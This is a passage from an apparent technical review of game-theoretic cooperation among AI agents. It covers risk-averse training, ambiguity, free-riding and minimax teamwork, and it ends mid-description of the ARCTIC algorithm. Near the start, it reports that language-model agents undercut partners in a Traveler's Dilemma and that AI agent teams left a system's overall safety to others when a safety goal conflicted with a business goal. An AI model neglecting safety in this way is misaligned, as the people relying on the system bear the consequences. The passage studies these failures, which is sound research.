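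However, some AI agents undercut each other. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play a four-level Traveler's Dilemma and instructed each to maximise its own points. An agent gains 1 point by going one level lower than its partner. Two agents get 5 points each if both choose the highest level and 2 each if both choose the lowest. Across all pairings, the models averaged 2.19 points. GPT-4o, which still cooperated about half the time, averaged only 1.56 because other models undercut it. In a simulated population where higher-scoring models spread, the average fell to 2.00.

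The models did better when they played repeatedly, averaging 3.08, so the single-round result doesn't mean they will always undercut each other. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B earned between 4.82 and 5.00 in a Traveler's Dilemma, however much of the game's history it could see. So the objection that such games are contrived is fair for many people and some models, but not for agents that are good at maximising their own score in a single round.

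Teams of AI agents also fail for reasons other than undercutting. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) compares teams with single agents on tasks where a safety goal conflicts with a business goal. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, as agents kept to their own part and left the safety of the whole system to others. A safety lead and a written safety specification helped most. *Worse Together* (2026) describes four environments in which separate agents for several users often did worse than a single coordinator, partly because the agents participated less over time or left work unfinished.

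Agents can even fail because they are too similar. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services with limited capacity. The groups wasted less capacity when each agent received a different number as input than when all nine received the same number.

### What a shared payoff has to do

To prevent undercutting, each agent must have a large enough stake in the group's result that it would lose at least as much as it gained from any step away from cooperation. In the quality-choice game, an agent that goes from 7 to 6 gains 1 and lowers the total payoff by 2. Apt and Schäfer's formula therefore requires a welfare fraction of at least 1/2, the same as in the earlier two-agent Prisoner's Dilemma. This minimum applies with both eight and 1,000 quality levels, although the agents in the larger game already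 agree about almost everything.

Smaller steps require more sharing. The largest share that each agent can keep is

$$s = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{step size}}{\text{bonus}}$$

With a bonus of 4, agents can keep 75% of their own payoffs if the steps are 1, but only 52.5% if the steps are 0.1. As the steps shrink further, the agents need almost identical payoffs. A designer may find it easier to reduce the bonus or remove the small steps, for instance by accepting only work of quality 7 and treating everything else as 0. If the step is at least half the bonus, high quality is an equilibrium without any sharing.

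Agents that share enough to prevent undercutting may still fear that their partner will choose 0. If each agent keeps 70%, it is an equilibrium for both to choose 7, but also for both to choose any other quality. An agent that expects its partner to choose either 7 or 0 should prefer 7 to 0 if the chance of 7 is above about 11%. A worst-case agent chooses 0, because against a partner that chooses 0 it gets 2 by matching and only 1.2 by choosing anything higher. Even if the agents share everything equally, it gets 2 either way, so it is indifferent.

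Paying an agent for its own quality works better against this fear, because the agent receives the payment whatever its partner does. Without sharing, a payment of just over 2/7 per quality level is enough to make a worst-case agent choose 7. An agent that trusts its partner to choose 7 needs more than 1 per level, because it would otherwise gain by choosing 6.

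## When does fear of a partner's failure make agents contribute more?

Fear has mostly reduced cooperation in the games described so far. One exception was the snowdrift game, where a driver who plans for the worst case shovels because the other driver may not. Agents that share a reward can also do more when they fear that a partner may not do its part. This happens if an agent's effort is worth more when its partner does less. If the agent's effort is worth less in that case, the same fear makes it give up.

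### An adversary that pays for its changes

Qu and colleagues study agents that share a reward but pay privately for their own effort. Each agent allows for its partner's failure by scoring its strategies against the limited adversary introduced at the start, which makes the partner's expected behaviour more harmful but pays for every change. The score can also be calculated directly, without a search for the most harmful behaviour:

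$$U_i^{\tau}(x_i, x_{-i}) = -\frac{1}{\tau} \ln E\left[ e^{-\tau U_i(x_i, a_{-i})} \right]$$

Here $a_{-i}$ is the partner's action, drawn from its expected behaviour $x_{-i}$, and the exponential gives bad results extra weight.

The adversary's penalty for changing the partner's behaviour depends on the KL term, which measures how much the changed behaviour would surprise someone who expected the original. Suppose an agent expects its partner to defect 10% of the time. Raising that chance to 20% gives a KL of 0.04, and raising it to 50% gives a KL of 0.51. The penalty is the KL divided by τ, the agent's degree of strategic risk aversion, or caution for short. The penalty for any given change is therefore a quarter as large at τ = 4 as at τ = 1.

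The adversary can't use an action that the agent is certain its partner will never take, because the KL divergence would be infinite. This holds even when τ grows without limit and the agent plans for the full worst case. An agent that is completely sure its partner will cooperate therefore ignores the risk of defection, however cautious it is.

Qu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all agents' choices are noisy. They add a bonus for randomness to each agent's score, in proportion to a noise parameter ε. In games with a finite number of actions, agents then take better actions more often but still take every action sometimes.

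Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, use a different adversary that can also introduce actions the partner never takes. It has a fixed budget for moving probability from one action to another. In their example, a driverless car approaches a family that wants to cross the road. In one equilibrium the car keeps its speed and the family waits, in another the car stops and the family crosses, and a third involves randomising. If both sides plan for the worst case, the car stops and the family waits, so neither makes progress. If the adversary has a moderate budget, the car slows down while the family waits, which delays the car only slightly and makes a careless step into the road much less dangerous.

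### Two robots and the first theorem

In Qu and colleagues' main example, two robots push an object towards a target at distance 1. They have the same payoffs as the two agents with a joint target described earlier, who each supplied a third of the effort although both would have been better off supplying two-fifths. A robot that expects its partner to supply an effort *b* does best by supplying (1 − *b*)/2, so it makes up half of any shortfall it expects.

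With a noise parameter of 1, each robot's average effort in equilibrium is

$$m = \frac{1}{3 - \tau/2}$$

At τ = 1, each robot supplies 0.4 because the adversary makes it plan for a partner that supplies only 0.2, and the best reply to 0.2 is 0.4. Both robots prepare for a failure that doesn't happen, which offsets their tendency to leave work to each other.

| Caution τ | Partner's effort that each plans for | Effort each supplies | Shared reward | Utility |
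|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.056 | −0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | −0.037 | −0.103 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.020 | −0.100 |
| 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.44 | −0.006 | −0.105 |
| 1.71 | 0.07 | 0.47 | −0.002 | −0.111 |

The last two columns leave out the losses caused by noise, which are the same at every level of caution. Utility, the shared reward minus the robot's own cost, is highest at τ = 1, where each robot supplies the two-fifths that is best for both. When τ is above about 1.71, the robots work so hard that they are worse off than with no caution.

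The first theorem generalises the column for the shared reward. It applies to games with any number of agents, where the shared reward depends on total effort and falls quadratically on either side of a single peak, and private costs are also quadratic. In these games, more caution strictly raises the average shared reward. Qu and colleagues call this a "free-lunch" theorem because agents can become more robust without performing worse. But the theorem covers only the reward before private costs, and the robots' utility shows that those costs can rise by more than the reward.

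### How much the robots gain

Noise lowers each robot's utility by 0.75 when ε = 1, while the best level of caution raises it by only 0.011.

However, effort depends on caution multiplied by noise, so the robots can get the same benefit with much less noise if they are much more cautious. With ε = 0.01 and τ = 100, each still supplies 0.4 on average, and noise lowers its utility by only 0.0075. Its utility is about −0.108, better than the −0.111 each would get with no noise and no caution. If caution stays fixed while the noise disappears, the benefit disappears too. At τ = 1 and ε = 0.01, each robot supplies 0.334, almost the same as without caution.

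Caution also has an upper limit. For the two robots, τ must be below 2/ε. Above this limit, the harm from a partner's extreme behavior grows faster than the penalty on the adversary, so every strategy has an infinitely bad score. A robot that plans purely for the worst case has the same problem, because its partner might push with unlimited force in the wrong direction. For *N* identical robots, the limit is 2/((*N* − 1)ε). If ε = 1, it falls from 2 for a pair to 0.2 for a group of 11.

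The robots in the table are equally cautious. The theorem also holds when only one agent becomes more cautious, but that agent may end up worse off. Suppose one robot has τ = 1, its partner has no caution, and ε = 1. By Qu and colleagues' general formula, the cautious robot supplies 0.5 and its partner 0.25. The shared reward improves from −0.056 to −0.031. But the cautious robot's utility falls from −0.111 to −0.156, while its partner's rises to −0.063 because the partner can free-ride on the cautious robot's contribution. A designer who controls both robots may want to make them cautious, but an independent agent can't assume that its own caution will benefit it.

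### The same caution in the Stag Hunt

Qu and colleagues don't apply their formula to the Stag Hunt used here, but the earlier calculation did, and it showed that an agent whose partner cooperates 90% of the time should defect once τ is above about 2.9. At τ = 4, cooperating is worth about 0.54 and defecting about 0.63, compared with 0.90 and 0.70 without caution. The adversary raises the chance that the partner defects from 10% to 86% when the agent considers cooperating, but only to 45% when the agent considers defecting, because the adversary then has less to gain.

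Chicken gives the opposite result. With the payoffs used earlier and the same partner, the four values are the same, but those for cooperating and defecting are swapped. Without caution, cooperating is worth 0.70 and defecting 0.90, so the agent defects. At τ = 4, cooperating is worth 0.63 and defecting 0.54, so the agent cooperates.

The difference lies in what an agent gains by cooperating instead of defecting:

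| Game | Gain if the partner cooperates | Gain if the partner defects | Effect of more caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | −1/4 | +1/4 | Favours cooperating |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1/4 | −1/4 | None |
| Stag Hunt | +1/4 | −1/4 | Favours defecting |

A cautious agent plans for a partner that does less than expected. In Chicken, this makes the agent contribute more, because efforts are strategic substitutes, so one agent's effort is worth more when the other does less. In the Stag Hunt, the agent contributes less, because efforts are strategic complements and its own effort is worth less when its partner does less. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the value of one agent's effort doesn't depend on the other's, so caution doesn't change how much the agent contributes.

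The robots' efforts are substitutes, since each makes up half of the shortfall it expects. Efforts are also substitutes in every game the first theorem covers, because each unit of effort brings the total closer to its peak, so the next unit achieves less. The theorem therefore does not apply to tasks in which one agent's work is useless without the other's.

### Earlier work on ambiguity

Economists had found this pattern more than 20 years earlier, using a different model of caution. Eichberger and Kelsey (2002), in *Strategic complements, substitutes, and ambiguity*, studied ambiguity, a situation in which people can't or don't assign probabilities to what might happen. They considered symmetric games in which each agent benefits when the others do more. More ambiguity raises the equilibrium effort if efforts are substitutes and lowers it if they are complements. One of their applications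 was voluntary donations to a public good, where they found that ambiguity may reduce free-riding. (The paper's abstract gives the two directions the wrong way round, but the authors' later summary has them as stated here.)

That later summary is in Eichberger and Kelsey (2006), *Optimism and Pessimism in Games*, which adds agents that respond to ambiguity with hope. An optimistic agent gives extra weight to the possibility that the others will contribute a lot. This makes it contribute more if efforts are complements and less if they are substitutes, which is the opposite of fear's effect in both cases.

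Two extreme cases show how much fear it takes to change behaviour. *Dragon Slaying with Ambiguity* (le Roux and Kelsey, 2015) compares a best-shot game with a weakest-link game. In the best-shot game, only the highest effort counts, as when one knight can save a village from a dragon. In the weakest-link game, only the lowest effort counts, as when islanders each build part of a sea wall and the whole island floods if the lowest part fails. Each unit of effort costs *c*, between 0 and 1, and adds 1 to everyone's payoff if it counts.

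Suppose two purely pessimistic agents each give a weight δ to the worst case, in which the other makes the lowest possible effort.

- In the best-shot game, both make the highest effort if δ is greater than *c*. With little ambiguity, one would do all the work and the other would free-ride.
- In the weakest-link game, both make the lowest effort if δ is greater than 1 − *c*. It is enough for one of them to be this worried. With little ambiguity, the agents could settle on any common level of effort.

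If effort lowers an agent's payoff by 0.4, both knights go after the dragon when the weight is above 0.4, and work on the sea wall stops when it is above 0.6. The village needs only one knight, so some of the extra effort in the best-shot game is wasted.

### Free-riding and the second theorem

Qu and colleagues' second theorem limits how unevenly cautious agents share the work. It covers two-player games with a limited number of actions, in which the reward doesn't depend on who does what and both agents have the same private costs. The degree of free-riding δ (unrelated to the weight above) is the difference between the two agents' average costs. For any δ above zero, no equilibrium has more free-riding than δ once the agents are cautious enough. The level of caution required is at most $C/\delta^2$, where *C* depends on the reward, the costs and the noise.

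A free-rider depends heavily on its partner, so a cautious one has to plan for the most damaging thing the partner can do, which is to stop working. In the proof, both agents' strategies move towards the one a noisy worst-case agent would choose. Because the game is symmetric, that worst-case strategy is the same for both, so the difference between the agents' strategies shrinks.

Qu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which both agents get a reward of 1 if at least one of them contributes. An agent that contributes loses 0.4, and ε is 0.2. Without caution, there are three equilibria. In one, each agent contributes about 56% of the time. In each of the other two, one agent contributes about 88% of the time and the other about 20%. As caution increases, the two unequal equilibria move closer to the equal one and eventually merge with it.

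Qu and colleagues' formulas put the merger at a caution of only about 0.8. The theorem rules out a cost difference above 0.1, a quarter of the cost of contributing, only when caution reaches about 1,200. It proves that free-riding must eventually disappear, but its bound is too loose to indicate how much caution that takes.

When free-riding disappears, the main contributor gains a little but the free-rider loses more, so the pair is worse off. In the unequal equilibria, the main contributor gets about 0.55 and the free-rider 0.83, for a total of 1.38. At a caution of 1, each gets 0.60, for a total of 1.21. Since one contributor is enough, it is most efficient for one agent to do all the work. If the agents instead share the work equally through independent random choices, they may duplicate effort or both fail to contribute.

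The theorem also doesn't imply that agents work harder. If the reward of 1 requires both agents to contribute and everything else is unchanged, the game still meets the theorem's conditions, but efforts are now complements. The table gives each agent's chance of contributing in this game when both behave alike, calculated from the same formulas.

| Caution τ | One contributor is enough | Both must contribute |
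|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 94% |
| 1 | 61% | 34% |
| 4 | 71% | 18% |
| No limit | 95% | 12% |

In the right-hand column, both agents contribute equally little, so neither free-rides. Each gets about 0.50 without caution and slightly below zero at τ = 1, where they contribute often enough to lower their payoffs but rarely at the same time.

The theorem's conditions cover every symmetric game with two agents and two actions. The Stag Hunt used here, for example, has a shared reward of 7/4, 3/4 or 1/4 when two, one or no agents cooperate, with 3/4 subtracted from the payoff of each agent that cooperates. The Prisoner's Dilemma can be rewritten in the same way. Two agents that both defect fully satisfy the theorem, so it is useful to a designer only if there is also some reason to think that an agent that fears its partner's failure would contribute more.

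### Using uncertainty to raise contributions

If fear raises effort in a task with substitutes, a designer may be able to raise effort by telling agents less about each other. *Feedback design in games with ambiguity-averse players* (Koessler and Pahlke, 2025) studies players who learn only part of how others have behaved and plan for the worst behaviour that fits what they know.

In one example, ten people can volunteer for a task that gives everyone a benefit of 1. Each volunteer gives up 1/3 and fails half the time. If everyone knows who volunteers, only one person does so in equilibrium, because a second volunteer would raise the chance of success only from 1/2 to 3/4. Total welfare is highest with four volunteers.

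Now suppose everyone learns only whether there is at least one volunteer. Each of the four has to consider that the other three may not have volunteered. A lone volunteer succeeds half the time, which is worth more than the cost, so each of them volunteers. The other six know that somebody has volunteered, and helping a single volunteer isn't worth the cost of a third to them. Nobody has a reason to change their choice, and the task succeeds about 94% of the time instead of 50%.

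Even the volunteers do better than the lone volunteer did, averaging a payoff of 0.60 instead of 0.17. But the announcement doesn't guarantee this outcome, since any number of volunteers from one to ten is an equilibrium under it. The players don't have to be completely pessimistic. In a version where each player has different information, four people still volunteer if they put at least 62% of the weight on the worst case and the rest on the best case.

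Koessler and Pahlke also study public goods to which people can contribute any amount up to a maximum of 1. If each extra contribution adds less than the one before, efforts are substitutes, and vaguer information raises contributions. Suppose five people would each give 0.3 in equilibrium with full information, for a total of 1.5. If each learns only that the others give at least 0.2, each plans for the other four to give only 0.8 in total, and gives 0.7 to reach 1.5. All five do this, so the actual total is 3.5.

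If each extra contribution adds more than the one before, efforts are complements. People then contribute everything if they are sure that others will give enough, and nothing otherwise. Vaguer information can remove that assurance and lower contributions from the maximum to zero. Some public goods combine increasing and diminishing returns, because early contributions achieve little until the project gets going, and late ones add little when it is nearly complete. For these goods, too much uncertainty can reduce contributions to zero if a single full contribution isn't worth making on its own.

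In these examples the designer doesn't change anyone's payoff, but the extra effort depends on keeping agents ignorant of each other's effort. An agent that could watch the others would see that they do more than it feared, and would cut back.

### Evidence from people

Experiments partly support the theory. Le Roux and Kelsey found that people tended to contribute more than the equilibrium amount in the best-shot game and less in the weakest-link game, as the theory predicts for people who dislike ambiguity. The researchers also expected people to be more cautious with foreign partners, whose behaviour might seem harder to predict, but found no such difference.

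In *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments*, Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger experiment with a representative sample of 1,500 people from Spain. They placed participants in groups of five and gave each person 5 euros in a shared safe. A thief might take everything, but the group could make this less likely by paying enough into a fund. The amount needed was either 5 or 10 euros. Some participants knew the exact odds, while others had only vague information about the chance of theft, the amount needed, or both.

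A model of people who plan for the worst case predicted higher contributions when the information was vague. The measured effect was zero, and the sample was large enough that a sizeable effect would probably have been detected. However, the experiment made information about the thief and the fund vague, so it didn't directly vary people's fear that the others would fail to pay. It also avoided drawing attention to what participants didn't know.

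The results for individuals are more relevant to that fear. People who disliked risk contributed less and expected others to contribute little. Brañas-Garza and colleagues find this puzzling, because such people might have paid more to make sure the group reached its target. They suggest that participants assumed others would behave as they did. If so, the participants' own reluctance to pay caused their low expectations, and these results can't show how people respond to fear of a partner's failure.

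## Do agents trained with limited pessimism work with new partners?

An agent can learn to work well with its training partner and still fail with new ones. Qu and colleagues tested whether limited pessimism helps. Agents trained with it usually kept more of their performance with new partners than ordinary learners did, although none of the tests was a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt.

### How ordinary training produces free-riders

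The usual method for such tasks is independent PPO, or IPPO. Each agent uses PPO, the policy gradient method mentioned earlier, to increase its own reward while playing with the other agents in training, so it learns what works with those particular partners.

In the earlier game, both agents get 1 if at least one of them contributes, and each contributor loses 0.4. Without noise, an agent gains by contributing only if its partner contributes less than 60% of the time. If both contribute about 60% of the time and one happens to contribute slightly more, its partner learns to contribute less, which gives the first agent a reason to contribute even more. With the noise used earlier, they end up in one of the unequal equilibria, as a worker and a free-rider.

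The problem appears when the agents change partners. Suppose a designer trains many such pairs and then mixes them at random. If each agent in a pair was equally likely to become the worker, a quarter of the new pairs consist of two free-riders and another quarter of two workers. The game's formulas give these payoffs, leaving out the bonus for randomness:

| Pair | Average payoff per agent |
|---|---|
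| Worker and free-rider, as in training | 0.69 |
| Two workers | 0.63 |
| Two free-riders | 0.27 |
| Random mix of ordinary agents | 0.57 |
| Two cautious agents (τ = 1) | 0.60 |

The cautious agents do worse than the ordinary agents do in training. They do slightly better than the random mix because they all behave alike, so it doesn't matter which two meet.

### Training against an imagined partner

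The training algorithm of Qu and colleagues is called Strategically Risk-Averse Policy Optimization, or SRPO. Their definition of caution requires the most harmful partner behaviour for each strategy the agent might use. With neural networks, a fresh search for that behaviour at every step would take far too much computation. SRPO instead trains the adversary alongside the agent, an approach that comes from Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2025), in *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics*. Each agent has its own adversary, and training repeats four steps:

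1. The agent performs the task with its adversary in the partner's place.
2. A separate network, the critic, helps estimate how much better or worse each action turned out than expected.
3. The agent shifts towards the actions that turned out better. It uses the same objective as in IPPO, which limits the size of each change and includes a bonus for randomness.
4. The adversary changes its behaviour to lower the agent's reward, but pays a penalty for departing from what the real partner currently does.

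The adversary tries to maximise

$$-L_i(\theta_i, \phi_i) - \frac{1}{\tau_i} KL(\phi_i, \theta_{-i})$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the agent's policy, $\phi_i$ is the adversary's, $\theta_{-i}$ is the real partner's, and $L_i$ is the PPO objective. The real partner affects the agent's training only through the penalty. As the partner learns, the adversary has to follow it.

The penalty also guards against a known failure of adversarial training. In a cooperative task, an unrestricted adversary can refuse to do anything useful, so the agent learns nothing about working together. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) discusses a related problem called self-sabotage. Other researchers have tried to fix this problem by using a generative model to limit what the adversary can do.

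With the same amount of experience, SRPO takes about twice as long to train as IPPO. If the agents are interchangeable, they can share one policy and one adversary, which removes the extra training time.

### A kitchen where every move costs something

The clearest test of free-riding is a simplified version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game. Two agents on a 5×5 grid carry onions to a pot. Both get 1 point when either picks up an onion and 10 when either delivers one. Each agent loses 0.2 points for every move it makes and 2 for a collision.

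Qu and colleagues ran each method 30 times, then tested the agents with partners from other runs. In every IPPO run, one agent learned to free-ride, avoiding movement and living off its partner's work. Pairs of free-riders did badly, so the scores for all pairings formed a checkerboard. With SRPO, both agents worked. They earned more than IPPO agents even with their training partners, and their scores barely changed with new ones. Free-riding persisted at low values of τ and disappeared at higher ones, and SRPO did better than IPPO over a wide range of values.

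Qu and colleagues measure free-riding in their theorem by the difference between the agents' private costs, but in their experiments they rely mainly on the checkerboard. This is reasonable in Overcooked, where an idle agent saves the cost of moving. The checkerboard is weaker evidence of free-riding in tasks without such a cost, because two agents with incompatible habits could also score badly together.

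The researchers also compared SRPO with two other ways to prepare agents for new partners:

- **Fictitious co-play.** This method first trains a pool of partners and then trains a new agent to do well with all of them. Qu and colleagues trained ten pairs and saved each at an early, middle and final stage, which gave 30 partners of varying skill. The new agent did worse than SRPO agents with unfamiliar partners. The pool had converged on similar behaviour, so the new agent learned to free-ride on it.
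- **More randomness.** Forkel and Foerster had found in 2025 that a larger bonus for randomness helps IPPO agents work with new partners in the card game Hanabi. Qu and colleagues found that adjusting this bonus wasn't enough in Overcooked or in a game of tag.

The comparison with fictitious co-play covers only Overcooked and one way of building the pool of training partners. A more varied pool might have produced a better agent.

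SRPO's success in Overcooked is also purely experimental. Qu and colleagues prove that a simplified form of the training converges to a single equilibrium in two-agent games with a payoff table, but the proof requires 4ετδ to be above 1. Here ε is the noise parameter and δ is a lower bound on the probability of every action. An Overcooked agent has five actions, so δ can be at most 1/5. With the settings used there, ε = 0.1 and τ = 10, the product is at most 0.8, so the proof wouldn't apply even to a single-round game.

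### Tag, a warehouse and Hanabi

Three other games test whether the benefit extends beyond Overcooked:

| Game | Training steps | Runs per method | τ | SRPO compared with IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 30 million | 30 | 10 | Slightly worse in training, much smaller drop with new partners |
| Warehouse | 20 million | 10 | 20 | No loss in training teams of four, much better in teams of ten |
| Hanabi | 30 million | 10 | 0.01 | Smaller drop with new partners |

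In Tag, two chasers share a reward for catching a runner that the researchers trained beforehand and then kept fixed. They tested the chasers with new partners and against a new runner. IPPO did well in training but much worse after either change, while SRPO's performance hardly changed. Qu and colleagues again describe the IPPO agents as free-riders. But the reward, as described, doesn't penalize a chaser for its own effort, so a chaser gains nothing by idling. Training a chaser to expect an idle partner may still teach it to do more by itself.

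The warehouse robots fetch shelves and see only part of their surroundings. This test changes the team's size as well as its members, so it measures more than adaptation to a new partner.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Agents that train together can develop private meanings for their hints, which a new partner won't understand. Qu and colleagues used a small deck with three colours and three ranks, and tested teams of two and four.

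The value of τ makes the Hanabi result hard to interpret. At τ = 0.01, the adversary's penalty for a given change is 1,000 times as large as in Overcooked, so the adversary probably stays very close to the real partner. Pessimism may therefore explain little of the benefit. Unlike IPPO agents, SRPO agents also train with an imitation of their partner, and this alone might make private conventions harder to establish.

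### A debate between small language models

Qu and colleagues also trained language models to solve school mathematics problems in pairs. Each model first answered alone. In each of two further rounds, it received both models' previous answers and could revise its own. The models were very small ones from the Qwen family, with between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers then paired models of different sizes that had been trained separately with the same method. A problem counted as solved only if both models gave the right final answer.

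| Model sizes, in billions of parameters | IPPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 60.5% | 62.2% |
| 0.5 and 3 | 65.1% | 68.6% |
| 0.5 and 4 | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| 0.6 and 3 | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| 0.6 and 4 | 71.1% | 84.8% |
| 3 and 4 | 70.9% | 73.2% |

SRPO did better in every pair, but the gain was under 5 percentage points in all except one. The researchers also paired each Qwen model with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had received none of this training, and scored only the Qwen model's answers. SRPO improved accuracy by 1.6 to 8.4 points.

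Results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model show a problem with scoring joint answers. After SRPO training, it was right only 40.5% of the time with the Llama partner. When it was paired with the 4-billion-parameter model, both models were right 87.3% of the time, so the small model was right at least that often. It was probably adopting its partner's answers. Copying a strong partner gives a model a high joint score but also makes it vulnerable to a weak partner's mistakes.

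Each result also comes from a single training run, because training took 8 to 24 hours on two or four high-end processors. Qu and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and another run might change the smaller differences. So far, the evidence for SRPO seems to come only from the group that designed it.

### Training for the worst partner outright

SRPO's adversary stays close to one expected partner. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, start from a collection of partners and train an agent for the worst of them. Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with unfamiliar teammates without agreeing on anything beforehand. Their objective is

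$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\beta} U(\pi, \beta)$$

where π is the agent's policy, β is a probability distribution over the possible teams, and *U* is the agent's average score. Some teams include copies of the agent itself. During training, β shifts towards the teams with which the agent does worst, while the agent learns to do better with them.

This is worst-case planning over a limited set, since the adversary chooses the partner but can't invent new behaviour. Once training has found the best policy, the agent's average can't fall below the value of the formula with any mixture of the training teams.

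Villin and colleagues also tried a version based on regret, the difference between the best possible score with a given partner and the agent's actual score. If every policy fails with a partner, there is no regret, so this version doesn't waste training on that partner. But estimating the best possible score with each partner takes extra computation.

They first tested both versions on a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, a player scored 4 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting on a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The nine training partners included one that always cooperated, one that always defected and one that copied the agent's last move. The new partners were 512 random variations on these nine.

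| Training | Average, training partners | Worst score, training partners | Largest regret, training partners | Average, new partners | Worst score, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the lowest score | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 |
| For the largest regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 |
| With all partners equally | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 |
| With copies of itself | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 | 6.49 | 0.86 |

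Training to maximize the lowest score made the agent too cautious here. Nobody can get more than 3 from a partner that always defects, so training concentrated on that partner, and the agent learned mostly to defect. Villin and colleagues note that it never learned what to do with a partner that cooperates. Two copies of an agent that always defects get 3 each when they could have had 12, and this difference of 9 matches the largest regret. Training to minimize the largest regret gave up 0.74 of the guaranteed score and reduced the largest regret to 3.79.

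The cautious agent's high average with new partners doesn't show that it cooperates, because an agent that always defects does well by exploiting partners that sometimes cooperate. Such an agent gets 1 point per round, plus 4 more whenever its partner cooperates.

Villin and colleagues also prove a guarantee for partners that resemble the training partners. The worst score can fall by at most $dT^2r/2$, where *d* is the distance to the nearest training team, *T* is the number of rounds and *r* is the largest payoff. In this experiment the formula allows a fall of 11.25, which is more than the guaranteed score of 3. The agent still got at least 3 with new partners, because defecting guarantees that score against any partner.

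The results were very different in a cooking game where both chefs get 20 points for every soup that either delivers. Villin and colleagues trained ten partners with varying concern for others and varying dislike of losses, and another ten that they kept hidden until the test. These are the average scores over two kitchens:

| Training | Average, training partners | Worst, training partners | Average, new partners | Worst, new partners |
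|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the lowest score | 267 | 225 | 196 | 66 |
| For the largest regret | 232 | 144 | 172 | 65 |
| With all partners equally | 210 | 97 | 151 | 34 |
| With copies of itself | 125 | 16 | 117 | 7 |

Training to raise the lowest score gave the best average score as well as the best worst score. In principle, an agent that trains with all partners equally should have the best average with them. Villin and colleagues suggest that concentrating on difficult partners made learning faster. In one kitchen, the agent that trained with everyone equally still scored close to zero with at least one partner. Part of the advantage may therefore come from making better use of a limited amount of training. The results come from only three runs per method.

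Two differences from the Prisoner's Dilemma help explain why full worst-case training worked here. An agent can't protect itself from a bad chef by refusing to cook, because it gets points only if somebody delivers soup. The researchers also chose a team at random 5% of the time, so the agent kept playing with its better partners.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt

The Overcooked test has a similar advantage. Sixteen moves are enough to cross the grid and return, and they reduce an agent's reward by at most 3.2, while picking up and delivering an onion adds 11. An agent that expects an idle partner therefore gains by working. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting brings a higher reward whatever the agent expects, so SRPO gives it no reason to cooperate.

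The limited adversary makes agents more likely to defect in the Stag Hunt, and another form of caution has the same effect. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that subtract a penalty from an action's average payoff if that payoff is uncertain. Suppose hunting stag together gives each agent 1, hunting stag alone gives 0, and hunting hare always gives 1/2. Without a penalty, an agent should hunt stag if its partner does so more than half the time. The penalty applies only to hunting stag, because the payoff for hare is certain. If the penalty is half the standard deviation of the payoff, the partner has to hunt stag more than about 72% of the time.

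Ganguly and colleagues propose applying caution to learning instead. Their agent keeps a running estimate $\hat p$ of how often its partner cooperates and multiplies each change to its own policy by

$$\frac{1}{1 + \beta\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}$$

where β sets the degree of caution. With β = 4, the agent learns at half speed from a partner that cooperates half the time, and at full speed from one that is completely predictable. Smaller changes don't make cooperation more profitable, but they make the agent less likely to abandon it after a few accidental defections. In their Stag Hunt experiments, this method kept cooperation near 100% under heavy noise that made ordinary and prosocial learners stop cooperating, but it failed when the partner's behaviour was extremely unstable.

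## How can a cautious agent test a stranger without losing much?

An agent that always defects never discovers a friendly partner, while a patient adversary can exploit an agent that drops its suspicion after a single friendly act. Roman and colleagues propose that the agent cooperate on a budget, risking only what it has already won above its security value, plus perhaps a small initial stake. If the partner responds, even a tiny stake can grow into full cooperation in about ten rounds. But two agents that both start with nothing to risk hardly cooperate.

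### Safety with a small allowance

A strategy is ε-safe (epsilon-safe) if its average payoff is never more than ε below the agent's security value:

$$E[u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i})] \geq v_i - \epsilon \quad \text{for every } \sigma_{-i}$$

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Stag Hunt, an agent that cooperates with probability α gets (1 − α)/4 from a defector. Its strategy is therefore ε-safe if α is at most 4ε, so an allowance of ε = 0.01 lets it cooperate 4% of the time. Roman and colleagues call this allowance "risk capital", after the money an investor is willing to lose.

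The agent decides how to use this capital by combining two beliefs about its partner:

- **The adversarial belief.** The partner answers any strategy with whatever harms the agent most. In these two games, that means always defecting.
- **The cooperative belief.** The partner rewards cooperation later. If the agent cooperates with a probability of at least *x* in this round, the partner will cooperate with a high probability β⁺ in later rounds. Otherwise, it will cooperate with a lower probability β⁻.

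The cooperative belief is like expecting the partner to play tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other agent's last move. Both agents actually move at the same time, so the partner can't react to a strategy within the round. The beliefs are a mathematical device for treating an adversary and a friendly partner the same way.

### How ARCTIC works

The algorithm's name is ARCTIC, short for Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation. It has five steps, and the agent repeats the last four in every round:

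1. **Start with worst-case play.** The agent works out its security value $v_i$ and sets its risk capital ε to 0. It assumes that a friendly partner will always cooperate after seeing enough cooperation and never otherwise, so β⁺ = 1 and β⁻ = 0. The designer chooses *x* and β, the chance that a friendly partner cooperates in the current round.
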